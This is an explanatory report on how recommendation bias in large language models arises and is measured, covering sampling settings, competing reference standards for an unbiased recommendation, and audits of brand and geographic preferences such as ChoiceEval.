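# Bias in recommendations made by large language models: how to measure it, and what open-weight models contribute

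## How a language model produces a recommendation, and where bias can enter

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and people use them to decide which phone to buy, what to study, where to put their savings and whom to interview for a job. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement of ChatGPT use in which requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of conversations.

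Recommendation bias is a systematic difference between what a model recommends and a stated reference standard, which is the pattern of answers an unbiased recommender would give. One odd answer is weak evidence of bias, because the way a model generates text means it can answer the same question differently a minute later.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone types "Which running shoes should I buy?" The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. This process repeats until the reply is complete, and it produces brand names in the same way as other words. When the reply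 reaches "I'd suggest a pair of", some brand names have a much higher probability than others.

Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Model memory, which many papers call parametric memory, is what the model has learned from both stages and can use without a web search. Either stage can leave the model with a preference for one shoe brand over another.

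Language models do not always recommend the most famous brand, and a small change of wording can change which brand they give. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, put short questions about 42 categories of brand to 102 models. The most common answer was Nike when the models were told to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when they were asked which brand they could recommend. Parikh also followed the request for a recommendation with "Which one would you pick?", and in 26 of the 42 categories the most common pick differed from the brand that models most often named. The questions were very short and gave no personal details, so the results may not predict well what models recommend in longer conversations.

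Chance also has a part in the answer. Usually the software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. Noble (2024), in *What is LLM Temperature?*, explains that a low temperature makes the most probable tokens more likely still, while a high one gives the less probable tokens a better chance. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

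pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In an invented case with only three possible brands, Brooks has a score of 2, Nike 1 and Asics 0. At a temperature of 1, the model recommends Brooks 67% of the time, Nike 24% and Asics 9%. At 0.5, Brooks rises to 87% and Asics drops below 2%. At 2, Brooks falls to 51% and Asics rises to 19%. The order of the brands is the same at every temperature, but the apparent advantage of Brooks changes, and close to zero the model would recommend Brooks almost every time. Comparing two models at different temperatures can therefore make a difference in settings look like a difference in bias.

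Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. One, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches at least a chosen total. With a total of 90% in the example above, top-p would keep only Brooks and Nike, so Asics would never appear, despite its 9% probability.

Researchers cannot always choose these settings. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature and both of the usual cut-offs. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes an error message stating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can set the temperature freely and read the probabilities directly, without drawing samples.

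Everyone else can repeat the prompt and compare the answers. NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for the university's users, advises running a script several times to get a representative sample of a model's text. Search Engine Land reported a test of how much answers vary, in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. The odds of getting the same list of brands or products twice were below 1 in 100.

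Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured how much a system's product recommendations overlap when it is asked the same question again. They put 117 real shopping questions to several systems three times each. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of shared products by the total number of distinct products. The average overlap was 18% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places among its search results. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as two products.

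Those differences come partly from sampling and partly from the web pages the systems read. The model writes a search query, software adds the text of the retrieved pages to the prompt, and the model answers using both that text and what it learned in training. Models vary widely in how often they search. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked three models shopping questions in Italian with search switched on. GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of cases, Perplexity's Sonar in all of them and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 44%. In a spot check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available for all 42 categories and used it in none.

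Even when a model searches the web, its memory affects the search. GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it receives any web results, so Monaco and colleagues reason that a brand in that query must have come from memory if the shopper didn't mention one. The model then chooses which of the returned pages to cite. Using OpenAI's API, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that searches returned an average of 37 pages per question and answers cited about three. A bias toward one shoe brand could therefore start in the model's memory, the query, the available web pages, or the choice among them, and the finished answer would look the same in each case.

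### Three kinds of recommendation task

In the running-shoe question, the user states a need and the model supplies the options. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares this with older ways of presenting goods to customers. A shop manager fills a shelf from a known catalogue, a search engine ranks pages that already exist, and a film or shopping site selects from its own stock. A language model answering from memory has no such list, so nobody can inspect the options it left out. Researchers need a separate list of competitors to notice an omission. Using such a list, Malthouse and colleagues found that L.L.Bean, a large American outdoor brand, was absent from all 240 sets of hiking-jacket recommendations they collected from six models with a plain request.

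In the second task, the prompt already contains the options, and the model picks or ranks them. For example, a recruiter might paste in five résumés, or a shopper might ask which of three phones is best. This task suits experiments because the researcher controls every word the model reads about each option. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), for instance, offered models one real brand among nine invented ones. But a supplied list skips the stage at which L.L.Bean dropped out. A brand that does well whenever it is listed may never come up when the model has to suggest options itself.

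A language model can also be one component of a conventional recommender system, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes the traditional design as a chain in which one module finds candidates, others rank them, and a last one re-ranks the result. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) surveys 116 studies that use a language model in such a system, 4 of them from 2023 and 39 from the first five months of 2026. In some, the model generates synthetic user activity as training data or writes profiles of users and items. In others, it ranks the items, explains the choice to the user, or coordinates the whole process as an agent. Any bias in the output then combines the model's bias with bias in the platform's records of clicks and purchases. From here on, this report mainly covers free advice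 and choice from a supplied list, because in both the model's reply is the recommendation.

### Bias toward options and bias between users

Some biases favour certain options, such as particular brands, countries, topics or the provider's own products, regardless of who is asking. Parikh found that when asked which AI assistant to use, Anthropic's models named Claude, their own company's assistant, in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. However, Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did.

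Other biases make a model treat users differently, for instance by gender, race, income or dialect. Das and Sakib (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked models to recommend 25 films for Ashley, a 40-year-old female chef, and then changed the name, age, gender or occupation. They also varied the person's region and, in longer prompts, whether the family had been affluent or impoverished. Then they compared the mix of genres recommended to each person.

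Two such lists can differ without bias. Das and Sakib distinguish bias from preference, which comes from interests the user has expressed and can justify some differences in what people are offered. This justification is stronger when the user has mentioned a taste than when only the name has changed.

Monaco and colleagues note that researchers who study recommender systems call the two concerns producer fairness and consumer fairness. Producer fairness means that sellers don't lose out for reasons unrelated to the merit of their products, and consumer fairness means that users get honest and unbiased suggestions. One answer can violate both. A model that steers people in poor countries away from luxury brands puts those brands at a disadvantage there, and it also treats people differently because of where they live.

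### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Access to the model determines what a researcher can find out about either kind of bias. A closed model is available only through its provider's apps or its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts and receive replies. Claude Opus 5.5, a current example, is available in Anthropic's own apps, on its developer platform and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An outsider can send prompts and read the replies, but sometimes cannot tell which model wrote them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, for example, could not confirm which model ChatGPT used for visitors who had not logged in.

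The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. The Chinese company Tencent released the weights of its flagship model, Hy4, on 20 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral had done the same with Mistral Large 4 three weeks earlier. Researchers can keep a downloaded copy unchanged, whereas a provider can alter or withdraw a closed model. However, at one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte of memory, which is one reason academic studies often use much smaller models.

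The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters but may keep the training data secret. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are versions of the parameters saved at different points in training. Parikh used OLMo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example. Its checkpoints made it possible to ask the same brand question after each stage of training, and its training data could be searched for the brand names.

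### From résumé audits to language models

The basic method for measuring this bias is older than language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements with invented résumés. They gave each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans and counted how many employers called back. Résumés with white-sounding names received more callbacks, and because the names were assigned at random, qualifications could not explain the gap. The swap test applies the same logic by changing one detail of a prompt, such as a brand or a user's name, and keeping the rest fixed. Audits of search engines contributed the practice of examining a company's system from outside by sending it queries and recording the results.

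Studies of recommendations by language models followed in 2023 and 2024. Salinas and colleagues examined job recommendations in 2023, and their work inspired part of *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), an early study of brands. The brand study tested three open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, alongside the closed GPT-4o. All four models are now old, and the open-weight ones were small even then, with seven or eight billion parameters each.

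Kamruzzaman and colleagues first had models fill gaps in sentences. Some sentences mentioned a global or local brand of shoes, for example, and the model chose "fashionable", "unfashionable" or "alright" to describe it. Others gave the adjective and had the model choose the brand. The researchers measured the association with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when there is no association and 1 when it is perfect. All four models linked global brands with the favourable words in both directions, with values from 0.04 to 0.49. But the prompts also labelled each brand as global or local, and in most of the comparisons the link grew stronger when the researchers removed the brand names and left only the labels. For GPT-4o, tau rose from 0.14 to 0.39 in one direction and from 0.06 to 0.57 in the other. Much of the effect may therefore come from the words "global" and "local" rather than from the brands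 themselves.

In a second experiment, the models chose between a luxury and a non-luxury brand as a gift for each of two friends, one in a rich country and one in a poor one. GPT-4o proposed the luxury brand for 99% of the friends in rich countries and 2% of those in poor ones, and the open-weight models also proposed it more often for friends in rich countries. The prompt mentioned both countries together, which may have led the models to make a distinction they would not make if asked about a single friend.

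In the last experiment, a shopper named a home country and asked whether to buy a global or a local brand at the same price. GPT-4o recommended the local brand 75% of the time, Mistral-7B 76% and Llama-3-8B 85%, although all three had associated local brands with less flattering words in the first experiment. Their word associations were therefore a poor guide to their recommendations. Gemma-7B recommended the local brand only 23% of the time, so a researcher who tested it alone, as a downloadable substitute for GPT-4o, would have got the direction of GPT-4o's preference wrong.

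## Deciding what an unbiased recommendation would look like

A count of recommendations measures prominence, which is how often and how high an option appears in a model's answers. The count is evidence of bias only if someone has specified how often the option should appear, and for many questions nobody has. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, make this point about their own counts of AI-related advice, and they consult official wage and education records before claiming bias.

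Suppose five kettle brands have comparable prices, features and test results. One of them, Alder, holds 40% of the market, and a model names it first in 60% of its answers. Relative to market share, the model favours Alder by 20 percentage points. If each brand should come first equally often, Alder should be first in 20% of answers, and the model favours it by 40 points. The bias measured in the same answers therefore depends on the reference standard, and other standards would give other results.

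### Equal rank for equal product information

Monaco and colleagues judge models by "equal rank at equal content", meaning that a product should get the same position under any brand name if its description stays the same. To apply this to Alder, a researcher would put each brand's name in turn on one kettle description and have the model rank it against the same competitors. The bias is the number of places the kettle gains under the name Alder. The original 60% figure doesn't measure this bias, because the model gave those answers without fixed descriptions.

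This standard assumes that the description contains everything a buyer should care about, but often it doesn't. As Chu and Hou point out in *Incumbent Advantage*, a brand name in such a test stands for all that the model has learned about the brand, including its product lines, endorsements and what customers think of it. If Alder's kettles last longer and the description leaves this out, a model that puts Alder first may be using good information.

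### Agreement with recorded outcomes

A researcher can also compare the model's answers with real-world measurements, such as wages, investment returns or repair rates. For kettles, the measurement might be how many of each brand failed within three years. If Alder's failed least, even by a small margin, a model that served only the buyer would name Alder first every time, so by this standard 60% is too low.

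The record has to measure what the user wants, and it may not. For example, wage data show what employers paid, which can reflect discrimination as well as the value of the work. A new product has hardly any record to compare a recommendation with. An inaccurate estimate is also different from a bad recommendation, since a model can overestimate a profession's pay without advising anyone to enter it.

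### Agreement with market share or professional practice

Using market share as the standard assumes that buyers' past choices are some indication of quality, but sales also depend on advertising, shop space and habit. Whether models seem to favour popular brands can also depend on how popularity is measured. Malthouse and colleagues compared brands' prominence in models' recommendations with brand salience, a survey measure of how readily a brand comes to mind, and with Google search interest. To measure prominence, they scored a brand 1 when a model listed it first, ½ when second, ⅓ when third and 0 when it was absent, and averaged the scores. Disney Cruise Line, with a salience of 111, scored only 0.015, while Viking scored much higher with a salience of 70. Outside cruises, salience was barely related to prominence. But search interest had a correlation of 0.63 with prominence, on transformed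 scales.

For some tasks, professionals' choices can replace sales figures as the baseline. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The models chose papers up to 4.5 times as highly cited as the ones the human authors had chosen for the same kind of citation. The gap was much smaller when the citation contrasted the new work with earlier work. These figures cover only the models' references that matched a database record, which made up 40% to 82% of the total, depending on the model.

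The human authors were also biased toward their own work and that of direct collaborators, which made up between 7% and 10% of their citations but at most 1.6% of the models'. The prompts left out the authors' names, which may explain part of the difference. If professional practice were the standard, the models would have to cite the authors and their collaborators more often, and few readers would want that.

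Comparisons with the make-up of a profession have the same problem, because a model passes if it reproduces whatever imbalance the profession already has. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) compared the gender, race and country of scholars recommended by language models with real-world proportions. It found no significant differences and concluded that the models did not favour men, white scholars or scholars from developed countries.

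### Equal exposure for all suppliers

Exposure is an estimate of how much attention an option receives at its position in a list. Researchers often give position r the weight

w(r) = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

so that first place counts 1, second place 0.63 and fifth place 0.39. Suppose every answer ranks all five kettle brands, with Alder first in 60% of them and last in the rest. Alder's share of the total exposure is then about 26%, which is 6 points above an equal share. The earlier excess of 40 points counted first places only.

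"Equal" also has several meanings. *TFROM* (2021), a method for balancing the interests of customers and providers, defines uniform exposure as exposure in proportion to the number of items each provider offers. If Alder makes eight of the twenty kettles on sale, its fair share of exposure is 40%. *TFROM* also offers a version in which exposure rises with the quality of the items. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, describe another principle, which gives priority to increasing the exposure of the provider that has the least.

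The case for such standards is that ranking strictly by merit can turn a small advantage into a large one. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six job applicants: three men, who would each interest 78% to 80% of employers, and three women, who would each interest 75% to 77%. A ranking by relevance puts all the men ahead of all the women. The groups differ in average relevance by only 3 points, but with the weights above, the women receive about 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims give 30%, which seems to be the difference between the groups' average weights, 0.71 and 0.39, and not a percentage of either.) They add that the 3-point gap might itself come from 3% of employers being biased against women, in which case the measure of merit already includes that bias.

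Equal exposure is a misleading standard when products differ in quality, because it sends some buyers to worse ones. Each brand's fair share also depends on how many brands are on the list. If the researcher finds five more kettle brands, Alder's fair share drops from 20% to 10%. Equal exposure also doesn't guarantee equal earnings, because exposure is only a proxy for suppliers' income (*Beyond Exposure*, 2026).

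Even researchers who agree on the target can disagree about which system comes closest to it. Li and colleagues measured inequality using an index with an adjustable setting. Low values give more weight to suppliers with little exposure, and high values to suppliers with a lot. On three datasets, the fairness ranking of recommendation methods changed several times as they adjusted the setting.

### The same advice for users with the same relevant needs

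Alder's 60% could be an average of 90% for men and 30% for women. None of the standards for comparing brands would reveal this difference, so studies that compare users need a separate standard. Under that standard, people with the same relevant needs should get the same advice. The hard part of applying it is deciding which needs are relevant.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed every group should be treated identically. They think identical treatment is sometimes wrong, and give the example of Google's Gemini recommending the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. Their own benchmark has 16,000 questions in eight sets. Half the questions in each set call for a distinction between groups and half do not. One score, difference awareness, is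 the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group. A second, contextual awareness, adds those correct answers to the cases in which the model singled out a group without reason, and is the share of that total that was correct. A model that made every correct distinction but also singled out a group in every question in the second half would score 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

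Four of the sets rest on facts, such as American law, and four rest on values. A wrong answer means something different for each kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models fail the value questions because they fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They had ten models decide whether group differences mattered before answering, and this method gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But one of those tests treats support for a special effort to recruit Black college teachers as the correct answer. An opponent of affirmative action would call the models' equal treatment a principle, and the test cannot show that this person is mistaken.

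Requiring exactly the same answer is also too strict, because almost any rewording changes a model's answer. *Compared to What?* (2026) measured the effect of changing one detail against the effect of a paraphrase that altered a similar amount of text. On MedPerturb, a set of altered medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect significantly different from that of paraphrasing. A fairer standard is that the answers given to two users should differ no more than the answers to two wordings of one user's question.

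### Whether a known brand is evidence of quality

A shopper comparing two identical descriptions may sensibly choose the brand with a reputation, since the descriptions contain little about repairs, safety checks or whether the company honours its warranty. Monaco and colleagues accept that established brands often go together with consumer trust, quality control and satisfied customers. Chu and Hou's results suggest that brand can work as a tiebreaker. Well-known names dominated when the products were otherwise the same, but when quality differed, product details explained 82% of the variance in recommendations.

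The objection to counting a brand's reputation is that a newcomer with the same documented merits loses every tie, and without customers it cannot build the reputation it needs to win one. A company founded after a model's training ended is at a disadvantage because of its age, however good its products are. Monaco and colleagues found that a page ranked 0.44 places higher, out of five, under its real brand than under an invented one, but that better-known brands did not rank significantly higher than lesser-known ones. The advantage seems to come more from being recognised than from a careful weighing of reputation, although fame is a poor measure of quality.

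Equal-content tests cannot settle this dispute, because they show that the brand name affects recommendations but not whether it should. Using market share as the baseline favours incumbents for their past success, and using equal exposure favours newcomers. To find out whether a preference for known brands is justified, a researcher could match products by price and specification, then compare their recorded failures and returns. If the known brands did no better, the preference does not help the buyer. Even if they did better, the model's preference could still be larger than the difference in quality justifies.

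Monaco and colleagues propose a related audit that would compare recommendations with an independent inventory of market offers matched for price and specification. They also suggest testing real brands founded after the training cutoff, with web search switched on. Using real brands would answer the objection that a model is right to distrust an invented brand because no such company exists. Neither test can determine how much benefit of the doubt a newcomer deserves before it has a record, because that depends on how one weighs the buyer's risk against the value of an open market.

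### How neutral are explicit baselines?

Few studies state their standard for bias as fully as Choi, Choi and Jang's *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (October 2026), which examines how models judge the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They distinguish bias measured against the real world from bias measured against an ideal world in which everyone is treated equally. They choose the first, arguing that countries really do behave differently. Using 722 Security Council records, they gave five tests to the closed GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight models, Llama 3.3-70B, Mistral Small and Qwen3-30B.

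The most factual baseline is a country's real voting record, used in a test where the model votes as that country on 66 draft resolutions that failed. Predicting support where the country voted against scores +1, the reverse scores −1, and errors involving an abstention score plus or minus half a point. All four models overstated support from France, the UK and the US, with totals from +13 to +25. However, a model that voted at random would average +0.5 on each draft a country had opposed and −0.5 on each it had supported. A model that doesn't know how a country voted can therefore appear biased for or against it, depending on how the country usually voted.

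In another test, the model reads a resolution that passed and is asked which permanent member vetoed it in an imagined scenario where one did. The baseline is zero for every country, because none of them voted against the resolution. But the model has to name a country, and each model gave about 650 answers, so no model could match this baseline. Three models named Russia most often, and GPT-4o-mini most often named the US. If bias means a gap from the real world, a better baseline is how often each country uses its veto.

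A headline test has the same weakness. The model writes headlines about a failed draft, and they count as unbiased if they are equally similar to headlines that show a country as supportive and headlines that show it as opposed. But if the country voted against the draft, an accurate headline would not be balanced.

The two remaining tests ask for opinions, such as which of two countries is more uncooperative or which contributes most on human rights. Choi and colleagues call their baseline for these a "pseudo" unbiased status. They use only votes on the 66 failed drafts, scoring a vote in favour as 0.5, an abstention as 0 and a vote against as −1. A language model decides which subjects each draft concerns. The formula then adjusts for how often a country sponsors drafts on the subject, which can change the scores a lot. A country that sponsors 10% of them gets +0.45 for each vote in favour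 and −0.10 for each vote against, while one that sponsors 60% gets +0.20 and −0.60. If each country votes once in favour and once against, the first scores +0.35 and the second −0.40.

On this baseline, China comes first in six of seven topics, including human rights. All four models placed China below its baseline in at least six topics, which Choi and colleagues interpret as a strong bias against it. But in the six topics where the baseline puts China first, no model could have shown a bias in its favour. The baseline also treats support for a draft as good conduct whatever the draft says. The baselines are not neutral, but Choi and colleagues published their rules, so readers can find these problems and recalculate the results with other rules.

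### Matching the standard to the question

| Question | Reference standard | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does a brand's name alone change its rank? | Equal rank for equal product information | Whether the description omits something buyers need |
| Does the advice turn out well for the user? | Recorded outcomes | Whether the record measures what the user wants |
| Do answers match what people buy or experts choose? | Market share or professional practice | Whether those choices were skewed to begin with |
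| Do suppliers get a fair chance to be seen? | Equal exposure, per supplier or per product | Who is on the list and how attention is counted |
| Do some users get different advice without good reason? | The same advice for the same relevant needs | Which facts about the user are relevant |

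## Asking open questions and counting what is recommended

The most direct way to find out what a model recommends is to ask it ordinary questions and count the options it names. Because the questions don't include a list of options, this kind of open-ended audit can reveal which brands a model leaves out as well as which it favours. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large audit of this kind, which used a method called ChoiceEval to test GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025. Newer models have since replaced all three. Only DeepSeek-V3 has open weights, so it is the only one that anyone can keep as a fixed copy and question again.

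### Writing the questions

People have different reasons for asking about the same product, and a good set of questions covers many of them. Rienecker and colleagues started from nine categories of user based on market research into values and lifestyles, such as people on a budget, people who care about sustainability and people who want convenience. GPT-4o adapted each category to a topic and wrote questions that such a person might ask while still comparing options. For airlines, users who care about performance and quality became frequent flyers and premium service seekers, and one of their questions was which airline alliance offers the most comprehensive benefits. The main analysis covers ten topics with 23 questions for each category of user, or 207 questions per topic and 2,070 in total.

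Each question went into a new chat with no other information about the user, so the model had to infer from the wording alone that the user was short of money. It would have to do the same with many real users, who type a single line.

A researcher can extend such a set by repeating or paraphrasing its questions. Repeating a question in exactly the same words measures how much the answers vary by chance. Paraphrasing it, for example by changing "Which kettle should I buy?" to "Can you suggest a good kettle?", also measures how much the answers depend on phrasing. Rienecker and colleagues ran each topic five times and compared the order of the brands between runs. For laptops, the rank correlations were between 0.95 and 1. In a ranking of ten brands, a correlation of 0.988 means that two neighbours have changed places. Chance variation therefore had little effect on the overall ranking, but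 the runs all used the same 207 questions, so they don't measure how the ranking would change with other questions.

A weakness of the design is that GPT-4o wrote the questions and was also one of the models tested. Its questions may assume an American setting or focus on features associated with the brands it recommends most. The researchers checked the questions by hand, but a sensible question can still have such a slant. Real users' questions, like the 117 that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used, avoid this problem but give the researcher less control over which needs they cover.

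### Turning answers into lists

When asked "Which airlines have the best reputation for on-time flights?", GPT-4o gave a numbered list with a comment on each airline. To be counted, the recommendations in this text must be reduced to five names: Delta, Alaska Airlines, Hawaiian Airlines, Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways. Rienecker and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the names from all three models' answers. It processed each answer five times, with some randomness, and produced an ordered list of five names each time. The names that appeared in the most lists formed the final top five, and their order in those lists broke ties.

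Majority voting removes mistakes that occur in only one or two of the five runs, but not those that GPT-4o makes every time, such as counting a brand that the answer mentions only as one to avoid. Voting can also change the order, because if one run misses the airline at the top of the answer, that airline gets four votes and drops below every airline with five. The original numbering may not be a ranking. GPT-4o put the three American airlines before the two Japanese ones, which could be a grouping by country.

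A person then merged different names for the same option, such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". Afterwards, a human reviewer checked 15 randomly chosen questions per topic and agreed with every list. Finding no errors in 150 checks is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain the main results.

How researchers merge names can also affect the findings. "Apple" and "iPhone" are the same option in a study of brands but not in a study of products. T-Mobile is both an American company and the name of European networks owned by its German parent. GPT-4o named T-Mobile in 93% of its answers about telecommunications, so a comparison of American and European companies depends heavily on whether the researcher counts it as American or European.

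Software can match names, but it makes mistakes of its own. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2025), Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues had two early versions of ChatGPT recommend films, music and books, then looked up each title in a public dataset and accepted the closest one if its similarity was above 90%. The usual formula for similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two names. By this formula, "The Godfather Part II" and "The Godfather Part III" are 98% similar, so if only one of them is in the dataset, the software counts a recommendation of the other as the same film. "Seven" and "Se7en", two spellings of one title, are only 80% similar and don't match.

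### Inclusion rate and conditional rank

The inclusion rate is the share of answers that contain a given option. The conditional rank is the option's mean position among only those lists that include it, where 1 is the top. If n of N answers contain the option, at positions r₁ to rₙ, then

inclusion rate = n / N

conditional rank = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Either figure can mislead without the other. Suppose a model names the kettle brand Alder in all 100 answers, first in half and fifth in the rest. Alder's inclusion rate is 100% and its conditional rank is 3. After an update, the model stops naming Alder in the answers where it used to come fifth. The conditional rank improves from 3 to 1, although Alder now appears half as often. If the update had instead moved Alder to fifth place in every answer, the inclusion rate would still be 100%, but the conditional rank would worsen from 3 to 5.

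A low inclusion rate with a good conditional rank often indicates a specialist. A maker of travel kettles might come first whenever a question mentions travel and never appear otherwise. A combined score can hide this pattern. With the score that Malthouse and colleagues used, a brand that always comes third gets the same average, ⅓, as one that comes first in a third of the answers and is absent from the rest.

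List length affects both the inclusion rate and the conditional rank. Rienecker and colleagues kept five names per answer, so an option in sixth place counted as absent and no conditional rank could be worse than 5. If they had kept every name, a model that writes longer lists would have had higher inclusion rates.

### What ChoiceEval found

For each topic, Rienecker and colleagues found the option that a model named most often and calculated its inclusion rate in the top five:

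| Topic | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla, 92% | Tesla, 91% | Tesla, 89% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 77% | Marriott, 64% | Marriott, 43% |
| Running shoes | Nike, 86% | Brooks, 70% | Nike, 73% |
| Telecommunications | T-Mobile, 93% | Verizon, 88% | Verizon, 86% |
| Laptops | Dell, 85% | Lenovo, 70% | Dell, 82% |
| Smartphones | Samsung, 97% | Samsung, 91% | Samsung, 100% |
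| Travel destinations | US, 49% | US, 33% | US, 32% |
| Universities | Stanford, 64% | Stanford, 85% | Stanford, 48% |
| Weekend cities | Portland, 28% | Asheville, 31% | Paris, 51% |
| Wine countries | US, 86% | France, 90% | France, 100% |

The average across topics was 76% for GPT-4o, 71% for Gemini and 70% for DeepSeek. Rienecker and colleagues conclude that the models have stable preferences and adapt little to the user. The inclusion rates alone don't establish that the models adapt little. Samsung sells both cheap and expensive phones, so a model could sensibly include it for almost everyone and still adapt the other four names. Breaking down Samsung's conditional rank by type of user would be more informative, since it could show whether Samsung moves down the list when someone asks for the smallest phone or the longest battery life.

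The figures are also slightly too high, because the researchers chose each favourite from the same answers they used to calculate its rate. Chance usually raises the rate of whichever option comes first in a sample. This matters little for Tesla but could matter for Asheville, at 31%. Choosing the favourite on half the questions and measuring its rate on the other half would remove the problem.

To look for a geographic tilt, Rienecker and colleagues assigned the options in eight topics to the United States, Europe or Asia. For each category of user, they counted the places that each region held in the top-five lists and calculated

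log [(American places + 0.5) / (other region's places + 0.5)]

The added 0.5 keeps the formula usable when a region has no places. They call the result a log odds ratio, but it is the logarithm of a ratio of counts. They then averaged it over the nine categories and tested whether the average differed from zero, which would mean equal counts. Undoing the logarithm gives the approximate number of American places for each European place and, after the slash, for each Asian one:

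| Topic | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 3.1 / 2.4 | 2.4 / 4.3 | 2.0 / 2.1 |
| Hotel chains | 3.2 / 11 | 5.1 / 13 | 3.3 / 6.4 |
| Laptops | 143 / 2.1 | 80 / 1.1 | 56 / 1.7 |
| Running shoes | 4.4 / 7.2 | 4.8 / 6.8 | 3.0 / 9.1 |
| Smartphones | 18 / 0.7 | 12 / 1.0 | 4.1 / 1.0 |
| Telecommunications | 3.8 / 140 | 21 / 36 | 4.8 / 23 |
| Universities | 8.6 / 143 | 12 / 42 | 13 / 140 |
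| Weekend cities | 5.5 / 15 | 47 / 47 | 0.4 / 1.4 |

GPT-4o named significantly more American than European options in every topic, and more American than Asian options in every topic except smartphones. The ratios for GPT and Gemini average between 8 and 13 over topics, but range from 0.7 to 143 in individual topics. Rienecker and colleagues' statement that the ratios approach or exceed 7 to 1 in all comparisons is therefore true only of the averages.

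DeepSeek's average ratios are lower, at 4.3 against Europe and 5.5 against Asia, but much of the difference comes from one topic, weekend cities. Without it, DeepSeek's average ratio against Asia is 6.8 and Gemini's is 6.7, so these results are weak evidence that a model's country of development determines its tilt.

The largest ratios depend on the formula as well as on the answers. Each category of user had 23 questions, so one run fills 115 places in the lists. A ratio above 77 is possible only if the other region has no places, and its size then depends on the 0.5 that the formula adds. Adding 1 instead would roughly halve the figure of 143. GPT-4o clearly recommended almost no Asian universities, but the exact ratio means little because it depends so much on the number added.

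Rienecker and colleagues also left out options that appeared in fewer than 5% of a topic's answers. This can undercount a region whose recommendations are spread over many names. If 20 European cities each appeared in 4% of the answers, together they would be recommended 80 times per 100 answers, but the analysis would count none of them.

### What the counts should look like

The test treats equal counts as unbiased, which is a questionable standard for most of these topics. The top ten of the QS World University Rankings for 2025 contain four American universities, five European and one Asian. A model that copied this list would have an American-to-Asian ratio of 4 to 1 and would appear biased. GPT-4o still shows a large preference for American universities when compared with the QS ranking. Its ratio of American to European universities was 8.6, while the ranking's is 0.8.

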